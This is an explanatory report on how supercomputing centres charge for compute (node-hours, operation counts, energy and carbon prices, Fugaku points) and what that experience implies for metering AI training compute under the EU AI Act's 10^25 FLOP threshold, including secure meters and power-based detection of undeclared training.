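OLCF, which runs Frontier, explains that its hourly charges are for what a job makes unavailable to others. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) says that providers charge for potential rather than actual use because they can't give an allocated node to anyone else. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Australia applies the same reasoning to memory. In *Energy-based Accounting Model for Heterogeneous Supercomputers* (Di Pietrantonio, Harris and Cytowski, 2021), a job that uses one core but all of a node's memory is charged for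 the whole node, because it blocks the other cores. None of these sources discusses a price per operation, but their reasoning implies that it would be the wrong basis for charging, because an operation count doesn't measure what a job makes unavailable to others.

### What a price per operation would encourage

If users were charged only for floating-point operations, some programs would cost little or nothing to run. The lattice-gas codes at the French center IDRIS would have been free because they used only logical and integer operations. Triad, the simple memory-bound calculation, reached about 5 billion FLOP/s on a Blue Waters node, so it would cost a fifteenth as much per hour as PPM while using most of the memory bandwidth. A center could also charge for each byte moved to or from memory, but it would then need a second reliable count, and a job that did nothing would still be free.

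The most serious problem with charging for measured operations is that idle nodes would be free, and idle nodes are the waste that centers most want to prevent. The user at TACC who requested seven nodes for a program that could run on only one would have paid for one node's arithmetic and had no reason to give back the other six.

A price per operation would also remove much of the reward for tuning. The fixes to the black hole simulation on Stampede cut a typical run from 19 hours to 14, which lowered the bill by 26% under hourly charging. The simulation probably performed about as many floating-point operations as before, so a bill based on operations would hardly have changed.

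The best argument for charging per operation is that it would reward better algorithms, since a method that solves the same problem with a tenth of the operations would cost a tenth as much. But hourly charging already rewards such a method if it finishes sooner, so the two prices would encourage different choices only when fewer operations don't save time. In those cases, a price per operation would favor a method that does less arithmetic but holds its nodes for longer, and would penalize a program that repeats calculations to finish sooner.

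A center that wanted busier nodes might instead give a discount for a high FLOP rate. Users could then lower their bills by adding useless arithmetic. The Blue Waters project used a fixed operation count in its acceptance test because of the same problem.

### Could users predict the bill?

Di Pietrantonio and colleagues at Pawsey wrote that they wanted a charging model simple enough for users to predict what a job will cost and estimate how much time to apply for. Researchers make that estimate months before they run most of their jobs.

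In one respect, operations are easier to predict than hours. A program that does the same calculation on the same input performs about the same number of operations every time, while its running time can vary with network traffic. But a user first has to find out the number of operations, and most programs don't report it. Many programs also repeat a calculation until the answer is accurate enough, so the number depends on the problem.

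The bigger difference is in the maximum possible charge. A user who requests 100 nodes for at most 10 hours knows that the job can't be charged more than 1,000 node-hours at the standard rate. The only certain limit on the job's operations is the theoretical peak, which for the NWChem job is 32 times what it performs. To be sure of staying within its budget, a project charged for operations would have to set aside far more than it was likely to need, or let the scheduler stop jobs when they reached a limit on operations.

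### Did poor measurements rule it out?

Billing by the operation would be difficult because counts differ between processors and the records have gaps, but these problems probably don't explain why centers never adopted it. IDRIS used counter data when setting allocations but still allocated processor time. Blue Waters also charged for node time, although its counters agreed with Linpack to within 1%.

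Records of node-hours also have gaps, as Showerman and colleagues found on Blue Waters, but the center repaired them and kept charging by time. If centers had wanted to charge for operations, they could have reserved counter registers and bought processors that count suitable events. They made no such effort, which suggests that they saw little to gain.

### What hourly charging leaves out

Under hourly charging, users who make their programs faster are charged less, but their bills don't help them find improvements. A bill for 1,000 node-hours doesn't show whether the job could have finished in 300. The PPM and NWChem jobs get identical bills, and the NWChem user's bill gives no sign that the program reached only 3% of peak.

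A project with time to spare also gains little by saving node-hours. On Fugaku, a group can't carry unused hours from one half-year into the next, and RIKEN (2025), the institute that runs the machine, reports that activity typically rises at the end of each half-year as groups use up what they have left.

Even so, users do seem to economize on what centers charge for. Kamatar and colleagues received 316 responses to a survey of supercomputer users, though not everyone answered every question:

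| | Node-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Knew how much their jobs used | 73% | 27% |
| Had taken steps to use less | 70% | 30% |

The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own behavior, and node-hours are much easier to look up. But the gap is large, and more than 80% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about finishing their work within their allocation.

### Measurements without prices

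Centers mostly use measurements to decide which users to help, as with TACC's nightly tests, Princeton's emails about idle GPUs and the charts at the Max Planck facility in Garching. Evans and colleagues report that TACC also uses its data to advise on allocation requests and job scheduling. A consultant can ask why a program looks slow before deciding that anything is wrong, but a tariff would apply the same formula to every job.

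The system could give some advice before a job starts. On Perlmutter, Cankur and colleagues found 2,947 jobs whose users had specifically asked for GPUs with 80 GB of memory. In 55% of these jobs, memory use peaked at half the capacity or less, so a 40 GB GPU would probably have been enough. They suggest that the system check a user's recent jobs and, if those used little memory, display a prompt recommending the smaller GPU. The readings came every ten seconds and could have missed short peaks, so the recommendation should leave a safety margin. A mistaken prompt would do less harm than a mistaken charge, because the user could dismiss it in a few seconds without losing any of their allocation.

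Performance can also affect how much time a project is allocated. Pawsey's specialists score applications for time on scientific impact and on the team's technical ability to use a supercomputer. As in the yearly assessment at IDRIS, people judge the evidence of efficiency only when a project applies for time, and their assessment does not change how much each job is charged.

Rules that enforce a minimum level of use tend to rely on simpler measurements. For example, OLCF's rule for canceling underused reservations on Frontier does not require counting operations. The second version of Japan's Earth Simulator gave each job exclusive use of its nodes and scheduled jobs by elapsed time instead of processor time, according to JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES2) System Overview*. A job that waited for data therefore used up its time limit as fast as one that computed.

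### Charging by energy

Energy is a good test of whether centers would bill for a measured quantity. A kilowatt-hour is the same on every processor, many centers already measure power, and they pay for the electricity. If the quality of the counts were the main reason centers don't charge for operations, energy charges should be common. But most of the energy examples are studies, reports to users or bonus programs rather than charges, and the clearest case of an energy-based tariff doesn't use measured energy.

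That tariff is Pawsey's, which Di Pietrantonio and colleagues designed for a machine called Setonix. It sets the price of a GPU node from thermal design power (TDP), the maximum power that a chip is designed to sustain:

GPU node price = (TDP of its GPUs ÷ TDP of a CPU node's processors) × cores per CPU node.

Di Pietrantonio and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical machine. A CPU node has 36 cores and processors rated at 300 watts in total, and costs 36 units per hour. A GPU node has four Nvidia A100s rated at 1,600 watts in total, so it costs

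1,600 ÷ 300 × 36 = 192 units per hour.

If the price were based on theoretical peak performance, an hour on a GPU node would cost about 466 units. For a program such as Relion, one GPU node does the work of 12 CPU nodes, which together cost 432 units an hour. Users would therefore save units by choosing the CPU nodes, even though those nodes' processors would draw up to 3,600 watts to do what the GPUs could do with 1,600. Under the energy-based price, the GPU node costs less than half as much as the 12 CPU nodes.

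This argument applies to charging for peak performance, not to charging for measured operations, because users who couldn't reach the GPU's peak would then pay only for the operations their jobs performed. But if an operation cost the same on both kinds of node, a job would cost about the same on either, and users would have no financial reason to leave the scarcer GPU nodes to the programs that benefit most.

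Pawsey could have used measured energy, but Di Pietrantonio and colleagues chose TDP so that users could work out a year's budget in advance. They compare this to charging for the cores a job requests instead of the cores it uses. In their view, the person who submits the job is responsible for filling the node. This is probably the clearest published case of a center preferring a predictable charge to a measured one.

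### Why a pure energy price is too low for idle nodes

An energy price shares a weakness with a price per operation, though in a milder form. Kamatar and colleagues point out that it lowers the bill for users who write efficient programs and also for users who leave their nodes idle. They therefore propose charging for the average of the energy used and the energy the node would have used at full power:

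charge = (measured energy + hours × TDP) ÷ 2.

Data from Polaris, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, show what this does. Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, analyzed a year of jobs. The four GPUs in a node draw about 200 watts when idle and up to 1,600 at full power, but jobs typically drew only about 400. For one hour on one node, counting only the GPUs, the charges would be:

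| GPUs | Energy price, kWh | Kamatar and colleagues' price, kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Typical | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Full power | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An idle job would cost half as much as a typical one under a pure energy price, but 90% as much under the combined price, so most of a typical bill would still be a charge for time. Kamatar and colleagues mention that a center could give the TDP term less weight if its nodes usually run far below full power, as they do on Polaris. That would strengthen the incentive to save energy, and it would also make idle nodes cheaper again.

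Cornelius and colleagues also found that a job's energy use correlates strongly with its node-hours. A bill based on energy would therefore largely resemble the existing one. However, the correlation partly reflects the huge range in job sizes, and jobs of the same size could still use very different amounts of energy.

Each job's energy use is harder to measure when jobs share a node, because the sensors cover the whole processor. Kamatar and colleagues divided the energy among jobs by reading hardware counters for each process and fitting a model of how the counts relate to power. Their energy charges on shared nodes therefore depended on the same kind of counters that an operation count uses, plus a statistical model.

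### Fugaku Points

Fugaku has the largest trial of energy incentives described here. Since April 2023, groups whose jobs draw less power than a standard value have earned points, which they can later spend on node-hours in a priority queue. RIKEN bases the standard on the machine's average power in the previous year. For each group,

points = (node-hours × standard power − energy used) ÷ standard power.

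Suppose the standard is 100 watts. A group that uses 1,000 node-hours at an average of 85 watts uses 85 kWh instead of 100, and earns 150 points, each worth one node-hour in the priority queue.

The points don't change the ordinary charge, which stays at 1,000 node-hours. But rearranging the formula shows how close the program comes to an energy price:

node-hours − points = energy used ÷ standard power.

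If a point were worth as much as an ordinary node-hour, a group below the standard would in effect be charged for its energy. A group above the standard is not penalized, because RIKEN counts negative points as zero.

Users can also use the formula to check whether they would gain by slowing a program down. Suppose a job takes 10 hours on one node at 100 watts, or 13 hours at 80 watts. The slower run uses slightly more energy, 1,040 watt-hours instead of 1,000, but earns 2.6 points. Those points don't quite make up for the three extra hours, so the user gains only if priority time is worth more than ordinary time. It often is, because jobs in the priority queue can start much sooner. In the first redeeming period, normal jobs waited about an hour there and 23 hours elsewhere.

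RIKEN calculates the points using an estimate of energy based on each node's activity, rather than directly measured energy. Fugaku's processors have the same design, but small variations in manufacturing can make their measured power differ by 20 to 30 watts, and the average is only near 100 watts. If RIKEN used measured energy, two groups running the same program could earn very different numbers of points because of the nodes they happened to get. The estimate avoids this by treating all the processors as equal.

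Groups changed how they ran their jobs. Users can switch off one of the processor's two floating-point pipelines, which saves power, and choose the faster clock speed. Among groups that earned points, the share of jobs using both of these settings and no others rose from 3% in the first earning period to 27.5% in the second. Eight of the ten heaviest users earned points in the second period, up from six in the first.

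RIKEN (2025), in slides for a workshop on energy efficiency, gives the results for the whole machine:

| | April to September 2023 | October 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that earned points | 161 | 170 |
| Average power per node | 97.69 watts | 94.07 watts |

Power per node fell by 3.7%, but there was no comparison group, so a change in the mix of jobs could explain some of the drop. Lower power per node also doesn't prove that the same scientific work used less energy, as the example of the slowed-down job shows.

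RIKEN R-CCS's *Executing high performance and energy efficient jobs on supercomputer Fugaku* (2025) reports that groups redeemed few of their points in the 2024 fiscal year. In April 2025, RIKEN made one floating-point pipeline with the faster clock the default. In one test, a vectorized program ran faster and used less energy with this setting than in normal mode, which has twice as many pipelines. An unvectorized version ran more slowly and saved almost no energy. The new default applies to every user who doesn't choose another setting, including those who ignore the points.

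Fugaku's accounts now list both node time and energy. In one example, a group with a limit of 1,000 node-hours also has an energy limit of 109,450 watt-hours, or 109.45 watts per node. The energy limit is evidently calculated from the time allocation, so the group still applies for time.

*HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies, Incentive Structures and their Impact* (2025) simulates a scheduler that prioritizes accounts according to their past points, power use or energy use. In one simulated day, the Fugaku formula favored accounts with low power use over those that had run three large jobs with high power use. The simulation shows that a scheduler could apply such a rule, but not how real users would respond to it.

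### A game with 90 players

Kamatar and colleagues tested how people respond with an online game. Each player had a limited allocation and a deadline, and assigned jobs to four machines with different speeds and energy use. There were three versions. In one, the price depended on running time and the game didn't show energy. Another had the same prices but showed each job's energy. The last used the combined energy price. After removing each player's first attempt and games that lasted less than a minute, they had 192 games:

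| Version | Average energy, kWh | Average jobs completed | Energy divided by jobs, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time price | 3,262 | 14.5 | 225 |
| Time price, energy shown | 3,142 | 14.9 | 211 |
| Energy price | 1,928 | 9.7 | 199 |

Showing players the energy use made no significant difference, but charging them for it lowered total energy use by 41%. Much of that reduction came from players completing a third fewer jobs. Judging by the averages, they used only about 12% less energy per job. Kamatar and colleagues couldn't give all three versions exactly equivalent allocations, so some players may have run out of budget sooner.

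There is better evidence that the price also improved people's choices. Players with the energy price used less energy than others who completed the same number of jobs, and for 16 of the 20 jobs they chose more efficient machines on average. They didn't avoid the jobs that needed the most energy. But players could move a job with one drag of the mouse, while a real user might have to adapt a program to a different processor and wait in another queue.

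A simulation of 142,380 jobs gave a larger estimate of the possible savings. The jobs used 328 MWh when users always chose the cheapest machine under the energy price, compared with 486 MWh when they chose the machine that would finish soonest. The simulation doesn't show how much real users would save, because its users followed fixed rules and a model predicted each job's energy on machines where it had never run.

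### Charging by carbon

Kamatar and colleagues also propose a charge for carbon emissions. It adds the emissions from generating the electricity to a share of those from manufacturing the machine:

charge = energy × emissions per kWh + hours × hourly share of manufacturing emissions.

The manufacturing share falls by 40% a year, so new machines cost more per hour than old ones. As an example, take the estimate by EPCC, the Edinburgh center that runs the British machine ARCHER2, that making one of its nodes caused about 1,100 kg of emissions. The hourly share would be 50 grams in the first year and 11 grams in the fourth. For an hour in which the node uses 0.5 kWh, the charge would be:

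| Electricity | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon, 20 g per kWh | 60 g | 21 g |
| High-carbon, 400 g per kWh | 250 g | 211 g |

With low-carbon electricity, five sixths of the first-year charge is for time, so the carbon price is close to a node-hour price. EPCC similarly concludes that, when operating a machine whose electricity causes few emissions, the best way to limit total emissions is to run programs as fast as possible and get the most work out of the hardware, even if that takes more energy.

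The two environmental goals can therefore conflict. In Kamatar and colleagues' simulation, users who always chose the cheapest machine consumed 491 MWh under the carbon price, 50% more than under the energy price, because they moved much of their work to an older machine with a low manufacturing charge. The emissions assigned to their jobs fell by 29%, but those from electricity nearly doubled. The manufacturing emissions had already happened, so the change would help only if keeping old machines in use led centers to buy fewer new ones, as Kamatar and colleagues argue it would.

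*Sustainability in HPC* (2023) suggests a simpler scheme that keeps the core-hour as the unit of charge. The scheme would charge users for only a fraction of the core-hours their jobs use at certain times, as a reward for reducing emissions. This discount would not require measuring each job's energy use.

### ARCHER2 still charges for node-hours

British centers have studied charging users for energy. The UKRI Net Zero DRI project's *HPC Jeep = High Performance Computing* describes a project that extracted energy data for individual jobs on two national services, ARCHER2 and DiRAC. It notes that centers had traditionally granted computing time without telling users how much energy their jobs used. A second report, *HPC-JEEP* (2023), analyzed the potential effects of energy-based charging on ARCHER2.

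EPCC sees a case for linking charges to energy use. In slides for a Cray User Group meeting, the center observes that users are hard to motivate to save energy if it has no link to their charges or allocations. It also says that charges should reflect the cost of the system, and that energy costs depend heavily on location. A formula that suits one center may therefore give the wrong incentive at another.

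Some centers report energy use without charging for it. Slovenia's Vega supercomputer can list each user's energy use next to their core-hours, though the figure covers the nodes but not the supporting infrastructure, according to IZUM's *Energy usage*. If users respond as the players did in the game, such reports alone will change little.

ARCHER2 had energy data for individual jobs, a study of how to charge for them, and an operator that saw the need for an incentive. But its accounting unit is still one node-hour, according to UKRI (2026), the national research funder.

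## What does this experience show about metering AI compute?

Supercomputing centers have shown that a machine's operator can count many of the operations in other people's programs. AI regulators want a similar number, the total operations used to train a model, but they usually don't operate the machine. If a developer cooperates, the easiest way to get this number is to calculate it from the model's design. The centers' experience is much less help with a developer who doesn't cooperate, because the centers' users had little reason to falsify a count.

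### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Its advantage is that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

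The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the main training run, when they reserve the chips. Hardware counters can't help at that stage because there are no operations to count yet. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the number to two significant figures and explain the method. If it is below, the developer must keep track of the compute actually used.

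The estimate may be off by up to 30%, which would be a large error in a bill but seldom matters for a threshold. It leaves the result in doubt only between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and its estimate were five times too low, the estimate would still be over the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

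Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office began by sending developers the first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

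### Chips × time × peak × utilization

Developers may use any method that meets the 30% margin. The guidelines describe two, and the first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the theoretical peak of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilization. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, this gives

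370,000 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is the same calculation as correcting node-hours by a fraction of peak, with N × L as the machine time, H as the peak and U as the correction.

For the formula to work, U can't be Nvidia's standard utilization metric, which can be high even when a GPU does little arithmetic. If a training run scored 95% on that metric but reached only 25% of peak, a developer who used the 95% would report almost four times as many operations as the run performed.

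The Commission's 50% is also rather high, given that training jobs on Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20%. If the model in the example really ran at 30%, its training took 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is outside the 30% margin.

Number formats complicate the choice of H. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but an H100's peak is twice as high in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. A developer who trains in a mixture of formats therefore has to know how much of the work used each.

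### How many operations are in 1,000 node-hours?

For the mixed scientific work of a supercomputer, U can vary a great deal. On Blue Waters, 1,000 node-hours could hold at most

1,000 × 3,600 s × 313.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

Of the five programs that the staff measured, PPM would perform the most operations in that time, 2.7 × 10^17 (24% of the maximum), and NWChem the fewest, 3.5 × 10^16 (3%). An estimate based only on node-hours could therefore fall anywhere in an eightfold range. A guess near the middle, about 10^17 FLOP, could be wrong by a factor of almost three in either direction. The range for all jobs must be wider, because these were well-prepared runs and some jobs leave most of their nodes idle.

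Machine time gives a firm upper limit on how much compute a developer could have used. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours, so a developer who used fewer hours than that, all in 16-bit formats, can't have crossed the threshold. For training entirely in 8-bit formats, the cutoff is 1.4 million chip-hours. A regulator could apply this test without counters, but would need a complete record of the chip-hours. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing, and Ansari rates their use for monitoring as "currently deployable", but each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out machines that developers own.

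The test can show that a developer stayed below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but not that a developer crossed it. At 20% of peak performance, reaching the threshold would take 14 million chip-hours, so a developer with five million chip-hours might be well below it.

A rule based on a machine's capacity doesn't need the correction. A US executive order issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025 required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, the 16-bit peak of about 100,000 H100s. Checking a cluster against such a rule requires a list of its chips and their data sheets, but doesn't show how much training anyone did.

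### Calculating the operations of a training run

Unlike a supercomputing center, an AI developer knows exactly what its job has to calculate, because most of the work is multiplying matrices whose sizes follow from the model's design. The Commission's second method uses this knowledge. For some large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the approximate formula is

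C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, counting repeats. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, explain the main steps behind such a formula. Each layer of the model needs one matrix multiplication to process the data and two more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In each of the three, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes six operations. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs

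6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula doesn't use running time or utilization (the fraction of peak speed achieved), so it gives the same result for a badly tuned run as for a good one. On Frontier, Singh and colleagues found that one matrix multiplication in a 320-billion-parameter model reached only 6% of peak with the default settings, while others reached 55%. Switching to a faster version of the slow one cut the computing time for each batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. The model needed the same arithmetic either way, but an estimate based on computing time and a fixed utilization would have been more than twice as high before the change as after it.

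The researchers calculated the speed of all their training runs using a published formula for this type of model. In a small experiment, the formula matched the operation count from Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiler. They also compared each chip's advertised 16-bit peak with the highest speed a single chip reached on a large matrix multiplication. They measured that speed themselves on Perlmutter and Frontier, and took the figure for Alps, a Swiss machine, from an Nvidia guide.

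| Machine and chip | Advertised peak, trillion FLOP/s | Matrix multiplication, trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak | Training runs, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter, Nvidia A100 | 312 | 280 | 90% | 49–62% |
| Frontier, half of an AMD MI250X | 191.5 | 125 | 65% | 22–41% |
| Alps, Nvidia H100 | 989 | 813 | 82% | 23–31% |

On Frontier, even a program that only multiplied large matrices would fall about a third short of the advertised peak speed. A regulator who assumed the same utilization for every type of chip would overestimate some developers' compute and underestimate others'.

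The share of peak varied by a factor of less than three across the training runs, compared with eight across the programs on Blue Waters. This supports the view that AI training is more uniform than scientific computing, but specialists had tuned these runs, and each measurement covered only a few batches. The share also fell as runs used more hardware. On Frontier, it dropped from 41% on 512 half-GPUs to 22% on 32,768, mainly because communication overhead grew. A developer therefore can't measure U in a small test and apply it to the full run, a problem that the calculated count avoids.

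### Two correct counts of one run

A hardware count can differ from a developer's declaration even when the count is exact and the declaration is honest. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of their declarations, but the chips still perform it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

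The results from Frontier allow a more specific estimate. Singh and colleagues predict that training a model with 80 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days on 8,192 half-GPUs. Their calculated speed for this model on that many half-GPUs was 571.4 quadrillion FLOP/s, so the total would be

571.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 25.5 × 86,400 s ≈ 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission's formula gives 9.6 × 10^23 operations. The first figure is 31% higher, almost certainly because it includes recomputation, which all the runs used. Recomputation repeats the first of the three matrix multiplications, which adds two operations per parameter per token and raises the 6 in the formula to 8. For this run, an accurate counter reading would differ from an accurate declaration by about as much as the Commission's whole margin of error.

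The law also adds up compute by model, whereas a center adds it up by job. A model's total includes its main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of any training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers don't count. A counter records all of this work in the same way, so someone has to decide which jobs count toward which model. Usually only the developer has the information to do that.

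*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building this link into the hardware. A security processor attached to each AI chip would send every intermediate result with a verifiable receipt showing how much computation went into it. An auditor could follow the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up the computation they record.

Adding up the receipts is difficult because they can count the same operations more than once. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends its result to chips B and C, which each perform 50 more and send their results to chip D. The three chips have performed 200 operations, but the receipts from B and C each show 150, for a total of 300, because both include A's work. The receipts therefore have to record where the operations took place as well as how many there were.

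### Who controls the meter?

A supercomputing center owns its machine, installs the monitoring software and decides which nodes each job gets. Its users gain almost nothing from a false operation count, since it charges them by the node-hour. The center can therefore let users take over the counters or switch the monitoring off.

A regulator may have none of these advantages. A large AI developer often owns its machines and controls all the software on them, so it would run the meter that measures its own compliance. If it rents the machines, the cloud company's position is more like a supercomputing center's, but the company also wants to keep a valuable customer. A developer whose model is close to the threshold also benefits from a lower count.

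Most of the gaps in the Blue Waters data came from a late start and technical faults, so an analyst could reasonably assume that the nodes missing from a job's data had done about as much work as the others. A regulator metering AI compute couldn't assume this if the developer might have chosen which data to lose.

Supercomputing practice has had some direct influence on the proposals. Ansari cites classifiers that researchers trained on datasets such as one from the MIT Supercloud, a university supercomputing system. The classifiers used indicators such as power, network traffic and GPU activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari considers this method ready only for cooperative settings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) has since tested a classifier against operators who try to deceive it, and notes that many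 regulatory proposals implicitly rely on such detection. Recognizing a training run is also easier than counting its operations.

Existing counters are a weak basis for metering compute when the user may try to cheat. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that the user can directly control and reset the counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, find that current GPUs provide little data that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced owner can modify the hardware or its software environment.

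### Proposals for secure meters

O'Gara and colleagues propose "secure meters", which would count much the same events as today's counters but which the user couldn't reset. A report to a regulator would work roughly like this:

1. A meter in the chip counts operations, clock cycles or some other sign of activity.
2. A protected part of the chip reads the meter.
3. It signs the reading with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
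4. The regulator checks the signature with a matching public key, which it received before the measurements began.

A valid signature would show that the reading came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the meter was right. Stampede's Sandy Bridge processors counted some operations several times, and their wrong totals could still have carried valid signatures. A signature wouldn't show that the developer had reported all its chips either, so O'Gara and colleagues also discuss ways to verify which chips make up a cluster.

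A chip's lifetime total has to survive power loss. Flash memory can store it, but writing to flash is slow and wears it out, so one proposal is to save the value about once an hour and use a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails. The counter also needs a much larger range than the ones on Blue Waters. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 would overflow a 48-bit counter more than three times per second and a 64-bit counter in about five hours.

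Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Adapting existing counters would be the cheapest approach and might be enough for domestic regulation of companies that cooperate. It is also the weakest against an adversary, who could access the counters through the firmware. A separate security processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect, but the metering would depend entirely on that one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

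Ansari, who supports metering, argues that a meter only has to make tampering evident, as in the international inspection of nuclear sites. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that no chip is tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues add that signed totals would let a developer prove how much compute it used without revealing its model or data. They also suggest that governments might need fewer export controls if they could reliably see how chips were being used. They want the research to start before anyone has decided whether to use the results, because new chips take years to reach the market.

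The main objections are that usage reports could expose trade secrets or military work, and that a government monitoring AI chips might use the information for other purposes. O'Gara and colleagues take these risks seriously. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in access for government agencies, which never came into wide use, partly because of concerns about privacy and security flaws. They would limit monitoring to large systems of powerful AI chips and disclose as little as possible. A single total per chip would reveal far less than the roughly 400 values per node that Blue Waters recorded every minute, although a total alone can't show which model the work was for.

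### Measuring from outside the machine

Some proposals avoid relying on the developer's chips to report on themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring the chips' power use and converting it:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy.

It doesn't even rely on the manufacturer's figure for a chip's peak performance, since the manufacturer might be helping the developer. Inspectors could instead compare the chip with known ones or examine its structure.

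The number of operations per unit of energy is as uncertain in this proposal as the fraction of peak performance is in the Commission's formula. On Argonne's Polaris, idle GPUs drew about half as much power as GPUs running a typical job, so a fixed conversion would count about half as many operations for the idle GPUs, even though they performed none. The proposal would therefore also use measurements such as temperature and active hours to estimate the chips' efficiency.

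*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes experiments on how much energy an operation takes. The researchers multiplied matrices of known size and calculated the number of operations, 2n³ for two n × n matrices, without using a hardware counter. They couldn't fix the GPU's clock speed on the platform, so they recorded it for each measurement.

Power readings may be more useful for finding undeclared training than for counting its operations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the regular rhythm that large training runs produce in a whole facility's power use. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective of eight hiding strategies, it caught at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of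 0.1%. In small-scale training, that strategy required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Tests on real facilities would show how well the detection results hold outside the simulations.

A regulator could also check whether the declared work leaves room for a hidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding up all the declared and verified computation and comparing it with what the chips could have done. This is difficult when chips run well below their peak. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. A declared training run that reached 40% of peak would account for 1.0 × 10^25. The remaining 1.5 × 10^25 is more than the EU's threshold, but it may only be capacity that went unused while the chips waited for data.

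Accounting for time would work better. The same proposal includes rerunning parts of the declared work. If a rerun sample took as long as the developer recorded, the inspector would have evidence that the declared job had kept the chips busy and left little time for another. The inspector would then be checking how many chips a job held and for how long, as supercomputing centers do when they charge for node-hours.
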